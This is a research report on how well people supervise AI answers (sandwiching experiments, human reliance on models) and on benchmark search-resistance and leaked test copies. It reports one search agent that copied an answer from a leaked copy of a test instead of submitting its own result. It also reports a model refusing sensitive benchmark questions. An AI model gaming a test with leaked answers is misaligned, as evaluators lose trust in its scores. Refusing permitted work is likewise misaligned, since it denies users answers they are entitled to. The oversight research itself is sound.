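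*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, after seeing the answers of a model that was right 60% of the time. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they kept 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At these rates, out of 100 questions, they would change about six right answers to wrong ones and correct 19 wrong ones, raising the score from 60% to 72.5%.

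In the other conditions, people did worse than the model alone. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 55.5% when they saw an expert's explanation. Even in the best condition, they missed more than half of the model's mistakes, although LSAT questions test reasoning and require no specialist knowledge.

The next table shows what would happen if people kept and corrected answers at the same rates with a better model.

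| Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% |
| 75% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 87.1% |

People with these rates stop improving on the model's accuracy once it is right about 81% of the time, because they have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, even though they judge answers as well as before. A better model's remaining mistakes would probably also be harder to notice, though people might learn to trust it more and overrule it less.

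Overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every answer scores 90% and catches no mistakes. Someone who catches almost half of the mistakes may score only 85%. If mistakes are dangerous and a second check is easy, the person with the lower score is the more useful supervisor.

### The 2022 sandwiching experiment

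The first sandwiching experiment used a much weaker model, which made it easier for people to improve on its answers. Bowman and colleagues gave participants 100 exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, or 100 questions about long stories under the five-minute limit. Participants could chat freely with the model, then answered a separate set of questions without it.

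| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study scalable oversight with the models of the time, but not as proof that talking to a model would be enough to supervise a more capable one.

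Participants devised several ways to test the model. On exam questions, some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation each time so that the model could not repeat its earlier answer. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On story questions, they asked it for a quotation and then looked for the passage in the text.

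Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. In real supervision of a more knowledgeable model, the supervisor would not get this feedback. It seems to have had little effect, though, since participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

The participants' confidence is more worrying. On the exam questions, it rose from an average of 54% without the model to 80% with it. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report that people sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject and had little opportunity to check them.

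### A simpler explanation for the gain

Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues later reanalysed the data from this experiment in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, longer conversations ended in fewer right answers, though the reverse might be expected if careful questioning had produced the improvement. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

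Recchia's team suggests that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People can do this without being able to judge the model's reasoning. The strategy works only while they know things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. The unaided score of 57.2% on four-option questions implies that people knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they took the model's direct answer on the other 57% of questions, and it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 75.6%, compared with their actual score of 75.4%.

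The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The data on conversation length are also inconclusive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway.

Recchia's team found no such pattern on the story questions, where participants had a better way to check the model. Even without reading the whole story, they had time to find a passage the model quoted and judge for themselves whether it supported the answer.

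### Two studies with less familiar subjects

Recchia's team then ran a study on subjects that participants were expected to know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants could question the model but not search the web.

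Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Participants chose the right option in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers.

Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgment. In 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation even though its earlier direct answer had been wrong. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the model told them, or did both. People can therefore catch some mistakes in subjects they don't know. But spotting contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

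Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for each of the two options before they began. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it improved their accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

The other study in *Confirmation bias* let people check the model's answer on the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew the model was usually right, but not always.

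The participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, and the model's were right 75% of the time. Doing research made the participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent their confidence in wrong answers from rising.

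If people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average make them less confident in a wrong answer. Recchia's team attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who had read the model's answer might find a page confirming one of its minor claims and take it as support for the conclusion. Errors on the web may also have misled people, since a model trained on web pages can repeat their mistakes. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because the team did not randomly assign anyone to search without seeing the model's answer.

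The study also had a comparison group of ten people who searched the web without AI help. The group scored 73%, almost the same as the people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored only 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers lowered the other participants' scores.

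The comparison group's average shows that the questions were not very search-resistant. The researchers had written or altered them so that people would not find the answer by searching for the exact wording, but this is a much weaker requirement than having non-experts fail. Web-only participants would score close to 50% on two-option questions that met the stricter requirement. Here they did about as well as the model, so the experiment lacked the gap between non-experts and model that sandwiching requires.

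Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions written by GPT-4, which did not improve their accuracy. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A supervisor may need help deciding what to look up, but poor suggestions can use up the time available for checking.

### Written answers and practical work

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Writing for METR (2026), one of the researchers who then tested novices in a laboratory notes that it was unclear how much such scores indicated about what a novice could do in practice.

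Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants worked on a series of laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

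Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Participants with access to the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend.

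The estimate is smaller than the roughly threefold improvement on written questions, although the models came from the same period. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise incorrect advice or know what to ask next. Practical skill also matters, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task where the researchers could analyse the effect of usage, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed.

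Time limits may explain part of the contrast. Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours over eight weeks to find information and try again, while people answering the written questions usually had 90 minutes. The longer period gave those without a model a better chance of catching up. On one laboratory task, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, which suggests that the models sometimes saved time even when the final result was similar.

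In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This suggests that a new trial might find a larger benefit, although novices would not necessarily carry out the better advice successfully.

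A larger study of written plans also had mixed results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared non-experts using a search engine with others using a model, and confirmed a material benefit in one of the four weapons-related fields they examined. In three of the four fields, participants needed at least one relevant college course, so they were somewhat better prepared than many of the novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

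## Why AI tools answer questions that web search did not

A chat model may succeed where a person with a browser failed because it already knows the answer or can work it out, because it searches more persistently, or because it finds a published copy of the test with the answers. All three raise its score, but they support different predictions about how it will do on new questions. A model that can work out one physics problem can probably work out similar ones, but copying an answer from a published test doesn't help with a question nobody has published.

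To find out which reason applies, researchers test the model again after turning off its search tool, removing the pages that contain the evidence, or blocking websites that host copies of the test.

### What models answer without searching

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested Perplexity's search agents on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The agents answered under five conditions: normal search, no search, search with Hugging Face blocked, search of Hugging Face alone, and search limited to pages dated before the question set's release. Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets, including tests.

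The agents' accuracy on GPQA barely changed across conditions, from no search to the whole web. Search mattered a great deal on the other two sets. It roughly tripled the score of the most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA.

The GPQA result makes sense if most of the benchmark's questions require a derivation. The sample question about two quantum states depends on a formula found in any quantum mechanics textbook, and a model trained on such textbooks does not need to look it up.

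However, turning off search doesn't show whether a model worked out an answer or had memorised it. GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions and answers may be in newer models' training data. One test would be to change the two lifetimes in the sample question so that a different option became correct. A model that had memorised the original answer would tend to give it anyway.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without search, although the questions should be harder to answer that way because their answers are obscure facts. A question counted as solved if any of four tries succeeded, so accuracy on a single try was lower. For the best model, MiniMax M2.5, single-try accuracy would be about 14% if every question were equally hard for it, and closer to 44.5% if it solved the same questions each time.

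A model doesn't need to have seen BrowseComp to answer questions that web search did not. A person looking for the college with a three-day event in 2002 would know nothing about most of the candidates, but a model may have learned about many of them during training and can compare that information with all the clues at once.

Newer models can also answer more of Humanity's Last Exam without search. In August 2025, the best score without search that Han and colleagues could find for a publicly available model was 25.4%. In a table published by R&D World (2026) in June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained more from tools, which raised its score from 41.4% to 52.2%. "Tools" can include running code as well as searching, so search may account for only part of these gains. Humanity's Last Exam seems to be becoming more like GPQA,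 where search made little difference.

### What searching adds

Tools still help a great deal on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that they raised MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score by 28.5 percentage points, to about 73%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, to about 70%, again counting a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded. MiniMax had reached most of its total without searching, while DeepSeek had reached less than a third.

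Persistence probably explains much of the gain. For each question, each model could take up to 250 steps, such as running a search or opening a page. Developers can also have several agents work on one question. According to R&D World, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, so the team failed on just over half as many questions.

But an agent that runs many searches may be trying to confirm an answer it has already guessed. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed library of documents instead of the live web. It removed every document that supported a correct answer, left only irrelevant or misleadingly similar ones, and let six models search as usual.

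These models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions with no tools, but only 6.2% when they searched the library without its supporting documents. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could have ignored the useless results and answered as they would have without searching, but they usually didn't. The researchers conclude that the models used search mainly to confirm their guesses, and did badly when they couldn't confirm them.

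This is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed. In the closed-book prompt, models were instructed to make their best guess when uncertain, while in the standard search prompt they were instructed to investigate rigorously and cross-check several sources. When searching, some models may have guessed correctly but rejected the guess for lack of evidence. For a supervisor, that would be better than a confident guess, even though it lowers the score.

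The researchers also traced where the key information in each query came from. In more than half of the queries, it first appeared in the model's reasoning instead of a retrieved page, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. This is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems, because a searcher can think of a search term without knowing the answer. A person looking for the eight-minute film, for example, would have to think of zero-based budgeting themselves, since no page would suggest it.

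More tellingly, the models often overlooked useful pages. After retrieving a document that supported the answer, they used it in the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Search results can make a model less accurate, much as they misled people judging news stories. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results. On 254 of these questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% without search and 11.0% with it. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change. It rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on questions whose answers change within a year, where the model had little useful knowledge without search.

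With search, GPT-5 improved from 37.8% to 63.8% on the same 254 questions. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is uneven because GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, while DeepSeek-R1 received Google results in its prompt. Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions and could not prevent it from finding them online. Even so, the results suggest that search helps much more when the model can identify which pages are reliable.

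### How agents do on recent facts

Models get little help from memory on questions about recent events. Every model tested on LiveBrowseComp scored below 2% closed-book. This also suggests that lucky guesses explain little of the closed-book success on BrowseComp, if its answers are no easier to guess than LiveBrowseComp's.

With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp, averaged over four tries. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models lost between 14 and 36 points. People solved almost the same share of both sets, so the new questions were probably not simply harder.

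Memory had helped some models more than others, and their ranking changed when they could no longer rely on it. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 by almost 17 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by nearly four points on LiveBrowseComp. Agents also answered many BrowseComp questions correctly in very few rounds, presumably because they had a likely answer from memory and only had to check it. This was rare on LiveBrowseComp.

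The drop may overstate the role of memory. All the models used the same search service, which returned at most ten results per query. Recent, obscure pages may have been harder to find through it than through the search engines people used. The researchers also left out methods many commercial agents use to summarise earlier work during a long search, which they note may have lowered the scores.

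Still, the LiveBrowseComp scores are the best measure here of what search alone can do. The weakest model did slightly worse than the human searchers, who solved 31% of the questions, and the best did about 12 points better. On facts they could not remember, the models were much closer to trained human searchers than their BrowseComp scores suggest. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

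### Copies of the test on the web

A search can return clues to the answer that come from the test itself, which Han and colleagues call search-time contamination. In one of their logs, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, then found a different answer in a copy of the test on Hugging Face and submitted the one it had found.

Access to the official copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face is restricted, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these users had also removed the marker text that helps AI developers exclude the questions from training data.

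The agents came across such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA, depending on the agent. These figures are approximate because they come from a simple program that looked for Hugging Face addresses containing certain strings of letters. The program could have counted unrelated pages, since its string for Humanity's Last Exam, "hle", also occurs in "athlete", and it would have missed a copy on a blog.

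The researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again to check whether agents did better on them because of the copies or because the questions were easier. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the copies had helped. On GPQA, the agents had been no more accurate on the affected questions than on the others, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them.

These copies had little effect on total scores and can't explain why search tripled an agent's score. If they affected 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they could have added at most 3.4 percentage points, and a 15-point fall on those questions would lower the total by about half a point.

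Other websites may also have supplied answers. Limiting the search to pages from before the test's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that newer pages had helped. Some of those pages would have been copies or discussions of the test, but others may have been ordinary articles on the same subjects. The date filter was imperfect because some pages lack the information it relied on. Even with the filter, the agents did much better than with no search, so much of the benefit came from older pages.

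The rates may not apply to other products. In mid-2025, search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### From a suspicious link to a copied answer

An agent can see a link to a test without reading any answers, so *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. The mildest, metadata leakage, occurs when search results include a web address associated with the test or with sites that commonly host test material. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, it retrieves the question with its answer.

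They looked for all three in six sets of medical questions, including 149 from Humanity's Last Exam, using the agent Tongyi Deep Research. A program checked the addresses and measured how much of each question's wording appeared on the pages. A language model then assessed whether a page gave the answer. On one set that people had also checked, the model identified 83.3% of the leaked answers, with no false positives.

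The table shows the share of questions affected at each level in Humanity's Last Exam and in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A question can appear in more than one row.

| What the agent found | Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | MedMCQA (2,089 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicious address | 48% | 74% |
| The question or its source, without the answer | 3% | 14% |
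| The question with its answer | 2% | 24% |

MedMCQA is older than Humanity's Last Exam, and exam-preparation sites and forums have copied its questions widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, many links looked suspicious, but few led to leaked answers. Counting links would greatly exaggerate how often answers leaked, particularly because any page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could count as suspicious.

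Explicit answers consistently improved accuracy, but links and question wording did not. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time in the round when it found a leaked answer and 90% one round later. The 8% figure is low partly because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which it saw no suspicious address (20.8%). The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions, so copying can account for at most two percentage points.

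On MedMCQA, copying leaked answers may have mattered more. Search raised the agent's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers had leaked. If it would otherwise have got 72.5% of those right, the leaks account for about five of the 15 percentage points it gained.

Leaked answers make little difference to a model's score when it can already answer the questions without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. This may also be why GPQA scores hardly changed when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face.

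It can be hard to tell whether an agent has found a leak or searched successfully. Another agent, Valyu, found the answers to 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, but the benchmark's creators had drawn those questions from research abstracts that Valyu searches. Finding the original abstract defeats the purpose of a test of medical reasoning. On BrowseComp, however, agents are supposed to find the page that the question writer worked backwards from.

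### Scores in late 2026

The leading models now answer most of the questions in all three sets. The table gives some of the highest published scores, with GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam for comparison. The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Next Web (2026) reported that model's release on 4 September. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from R&D World.

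| Question set | Model | Date | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not stated | 96.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Not stated | 95.3% |
| BrowseComp | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | June 2026 | Web browsing | 93.3% |
| BrowseComp | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Web browsing | 91.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | With tools | 74.2% |
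| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | None | 59.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | With tools | 57.2% |

The best models score so high on GPQA Diamond that errors in the answer key may account for most of the remaining gap to 100%. If the key is wrong on the seven questions that specialists disputed, a model that worked out every answer correctly would score 96.5%. A score well above that might mean the model had learned the key.

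These scores come from the developers, but when Epoch AI ran its own GPQA tests of eight earlier models, released between 2023 and 2025, it found no statistically significant differences from the published scores. For GPT-5, it measured 84.5%, compared with OpenAI's 85.7%. Its measurements had standard errors of two to three percentage points, so it could have missed a small exaggeration.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a user can get the answer, because some products refuse questions on sensitive subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retried the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond with this help, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. A validator using only Fable 5 could therefore fail to answer a question because the product refused it.

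Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions. It also reported that 60% of the index now depends on private questions or withheld answers, which are harder for agents to find online.

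### Which obstacles AI tools remove

A person searching the web can fail because the answer is not online, is hard to find or has to be derived, or because they can't recognise it. Of these obstacles, AI tools have done most to remove the need to derive the answer. Someone who asks a current model about the pendulum clock on a mountain does not need to know which formula applies, and the model probably does not need to search. The best evidence for this is how models perform on GPQA without search, although they may have memorised some of the answers.

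Both training and persistent searching help AI tools give answers that are hard to locate. A model may reproduce an obscure fact that was online when its developers collected the training data, and a search agent can look for newer facts. The island ferry's passenger figure would be difficult to get either way, because it is in a scan that no search engine has indexed. An agent might still find it by opening the harbour authority's files one by one, which few people would have the patience to do.

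If cheesemakers have never written down a rule, an AI tool can't recall it or find it by searching longer, though a model might be able to derive it from facts about milk proteins. If somebody then publishes a test with the rule in its answer key, a search agent can find it there. A question can therefore stop being search-resistant because its creators put the answer online, even if AI models have not improved.

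Some search agents still have trouble recognising the right answer. A model with enough information about fungi may pick out the word that distinguishes the edible mushroom from the poisonous one, but agents also overlook useful pages and rely on misleading ones. A published answer key removes this problem by stating which species is correct. Without one, a person who asks a model still has to decide whether to believe its answer, and may be no better able to tell the two species apart than before.

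## Re-testing a question set and reporting the result

A question that resisted web search in 2023 may be easy now, because a chat model can work it out or because someone has posted the answer online. Researchers who want to keep using an older question set can test it again with new people and current tools. They need to compare solve rates across several combinations of tools, because a single new rate would not show whether AI, the web or the choice of people had caused the change.

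### Running the re-test

Before anyone attempts a question, the researchers fix the wording, answer key, scoring rules and planned analysis, and deposit a dated copy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, also recommends registering plans before collecting data. If an expert finds a mistake in a question halfway through, the researchers should leave the wording alone, because earlier participants would not have seen the corrected version, and report the results with and without that question.

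Next, the testers search for leaked copies by looking up short, distinctive phrases from each question and checking websites that host datasets. Pasting whole questions into a commercial chatbot would give them to the company that runs the chatbot. Leaked questions should stay in the set, with their results reported separately, because deleting them would hide how much of the set had leaked. A model can also find copies online while it is answering. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company blocks a list of websites, uses a classifier to flag runs that look like cheating, and has people review every flagged run.

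The researchers then recruit people who have never seen the questions. Someone who has tried a question with one set of tools can't try it afresh with another, so each question needs different people in each condition. If three people try each of 100 questions in each of the four conditions that involve people, the re-test requires 1,200 attempts. At half an hour each, that is 600 hours of work. It would cost under $6,000 at the $9.60 an hour that *LiveBrowseComp*'s annotators earned, and about $60,000 at the rate of almost $100 an hour that Rein budgeted for GPQA.

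A random draw should decide who attempts which question with which tools. Zhang and colleagues instead alternated their ten written-task participants between conditions in a fixed order, so people could predict when they would next have a chat model. To balance the draw, researchers can prepare different versions of the experiment so that every question appears in every condition. *HumanVQA* used 96 versions. It also helps to train everyone before the draw, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial with a four-hour course on using language models. Whoever marks the answers should not know which tools each person had.

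Finally, the researchers report the tools, the exact model versions and settings, and the dates of the attempts. Keeping the same model throughout makes the result easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, and they added it to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results, but a more popular new model might have. Researchers can't keep Google's results page constant, so screen recordings are the best record of what people saw.

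The report should also cover participants who broke the rules. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the group without AI models admitted to using AI occasionally, and Hong and colleagues showed that excluding them did not change any conclusion.

### Five conditions, with an invented example

The table defines the conditions and gives an invented solve rate for each. Suppose the set has 100 free-answer questions. Doctoral students from other fields make three half-hour attempts at each question in each condition, all in November 2026. The model working alone also gets three attempts at each question.

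| Condition | Tools | Invented solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided web | Search engines and web pages, without AI-written answers or a chat model | 8% |
| Web with AI answers | The same, plus the AI-written answers on the results page | 20% |
| Chat model without search | Unaided web, plus a chat model that cannot search | 55% |
| Chat model with search | Unaided web, plus the same chat model with its search tool on | 60% |
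| Model alone | The same model with search, and no person | 70% |

People keep their browser in all four human conditions. If those with a chat model lost the web, the comparison would mix the benefit of the model with the effect of losing the web. People in the second condition are allowed to read the AI-written answers on the search page but not to send follow-up questions, because then they would be using it as a chat model.

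| Comparison | What the difference measures | Invented difference |
|---|---|---|
| Web with AI answers − unaided web | Help from AI answers that appear during an ordinary search | +12 points |
| Chat model without search − unaided web | Help from what the model knows or can work out | +47 points |
| Chat model with search − chat model without search | Help from the model's own searches, including any leaked copies it finds | +5 points |
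| Chat model with search − model alone | What people add to the model's performance, or take away from it | −10 points |
| Model alone − unaided web | How far the model is ahead of someone without AI | +62 points |

Comparing a chat model with the AI answers on the results page is less informative, because the two probably come from different models.

In this example, the re-test still supports the claim that non-experts rarely find the answers with unaided web search. They succeeded in 8% of attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 12%. If all the questions were equally hard, 78% of them would remain unsolved after three more people tried each one.

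The claim that people can't answer the questions through ordinary Google searches has much weaker support. When the results page includes AI answers, one attempt in five succeeds, and three people would all fail on only about half of the questions. With a chat model that can search, they would all fail on about 6%, so the claim that non-experts can't answer these questions with current tools no longer holds. Real questions vary in difficulty, so all three people would fail on somewhat more of them in each case, but not enough to support that claim.

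The results also suggest why the claim fails. The chat model helped a great deal without searching, so many of the answers must have come from its training data or its reasoning. A leaked copy found during the test can't explain that gain, although the training data may have included one. The search tool added only five points, with a confidence interval of about −3 to 13, so searching may not have helped at all.

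People with the model scored ten points lower than the model alone. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Many researchers would accept that as significant, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which makes this result only suggestive.

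The set could still be useful for sandwiching. If experts score 90%, the model is much better than unaided non-experts but still makes mistakes that experts can identify. Researchers could then look for a method that raises the score of non-experts using the model from 60% to above the 70% they would get by copying its answers. If experts score only 70%, this model is already too good for the experiment.

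### A standard report line

The conditions of a test are easier to keep with its result if they fit on one line. The line should name the validators, the number per question, the time, the tools, the failure rule and the date:

> In November 2026, three doctoral students from other fields tried to answer each question. Each student had up to 30 minutes per question and could search the web without AI. A question stayed in the set if all three students failed to answer it correctly.

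The line for Humanity's Last Exam would have to begin "no human validators", a fact readers can't learn from the claim that its questions are non-searchable.

Conditions that seem minor can change a comparison between people and AI. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, people answered 960 questions about images. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when they read the question first and viewed the image for as long as they liked than when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time. Of the 101 test reports examined for *HumanVQA*, 28 gave a human score without stating how many people took part. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al.) reviewed 113 sets of human results and also found shortcomings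 in the methods and their documentation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already has requirements for reporting human results. It sets a minimum for each item and awards full credit for more detail.

| Information | Report line | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Yes | Total number and qualifications; recruitment for full credit |
| Number of people per question | Yes | Not required |
| Time | Per question | Time allowed; time spent on a typical question for full credit |
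| Tools | Yes | Yes |
| Failure rule | Yes | Not required |
| Date of the attempts | Yes | Not required |
| Pay or other motivation | No | For full credit |
| Scores and their uncertainty | No | Scores; uncertainty for full credit |

STREAM is meant for reporting how well people did on a finished test, so it doesn't need a failure rule. The missing date is a bigger problem, because experts in its sample report have "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools", and what that covers keeps changing. Time should also be stated per question. The sample's experts have eight hours for the whole test but spend an average of seven and a half minutes on each question.

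The report line leaves out pay, recruitment and uncertainty, which affect how much readers should trust the result. It can appear next to a score, but a full report still needs the details that STREAM requires.

STREAM does not cover randomised comparisons between people with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a fill-in-the-blank sentence for them. For the invented example, it would read: "For doctoral students from other fields, a chat model without search raised the solve rate on these 100 questions by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41 to 53), compared with unaided web search, in half-hour attempts in November 2026; claims about other people, questions and models need further evidence." Nobody has tested whether following these guidelines improves research, but a claim that doesn't fit the sentence is probably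 too broad.

### Making a set resistant again

If a set fails its re-test, researchers can write new questions that are harder for current tools. The main methods for doing this differ in cost and in how long they stay effective.

| Method | Main cost | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the last 90 days | People must keep writing and checking new questions | Models learn the facts in later training; search agents can find some answers immediately |
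| Private material | Outsiders can't inspect the questions | The material leaks, or a model works out the answers |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | Specialists must write the questions and other specialists check them | Someone writes the knowledge down, or a model infers it |
| Longer derivations | Experts must check every step | Models make fewer mistakes per step |

Asking about **recent facts** largely prevents models from answering from memory. Without search, models scored under 2% on *LiveBrowseComp*. Its researchers acknowledge that the 90-day limit is approximate, because some facts leak early and models stop training at different times. Replacing all 335 questions about every 90 days would require about 1,340 a year. At the annotators' pay, three half-hour attempts at each would cost up to $19,300, excluding the writing, the other checks and the questions that fail. A new set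 would only partly stop search agents, which scored between 28% and 43% on the first one. Its answers would also be easy to check, which would limit its use in oversight research.

Keeping test material private prevents a model from copying an answer, but not from working it out. OpenAI tested its models on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and every model it reported beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of about 30 hours designing and building each of their eight research-planning tasks, which they also keep private. The best model they tested still outperformed the best human attempts overall, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt.

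**Unwritten practical knowledge** is harder for a model to get from its training or from the web. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, each describing an experiment that had gone wrong. When 12 other scientists with doctorates took the test, the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Questions that most experts get wrong are poor material for sandwiching, even if non-experts also get them wrong, because it is hard to tell whether the experts lack particular experience or the answer key is wrong.

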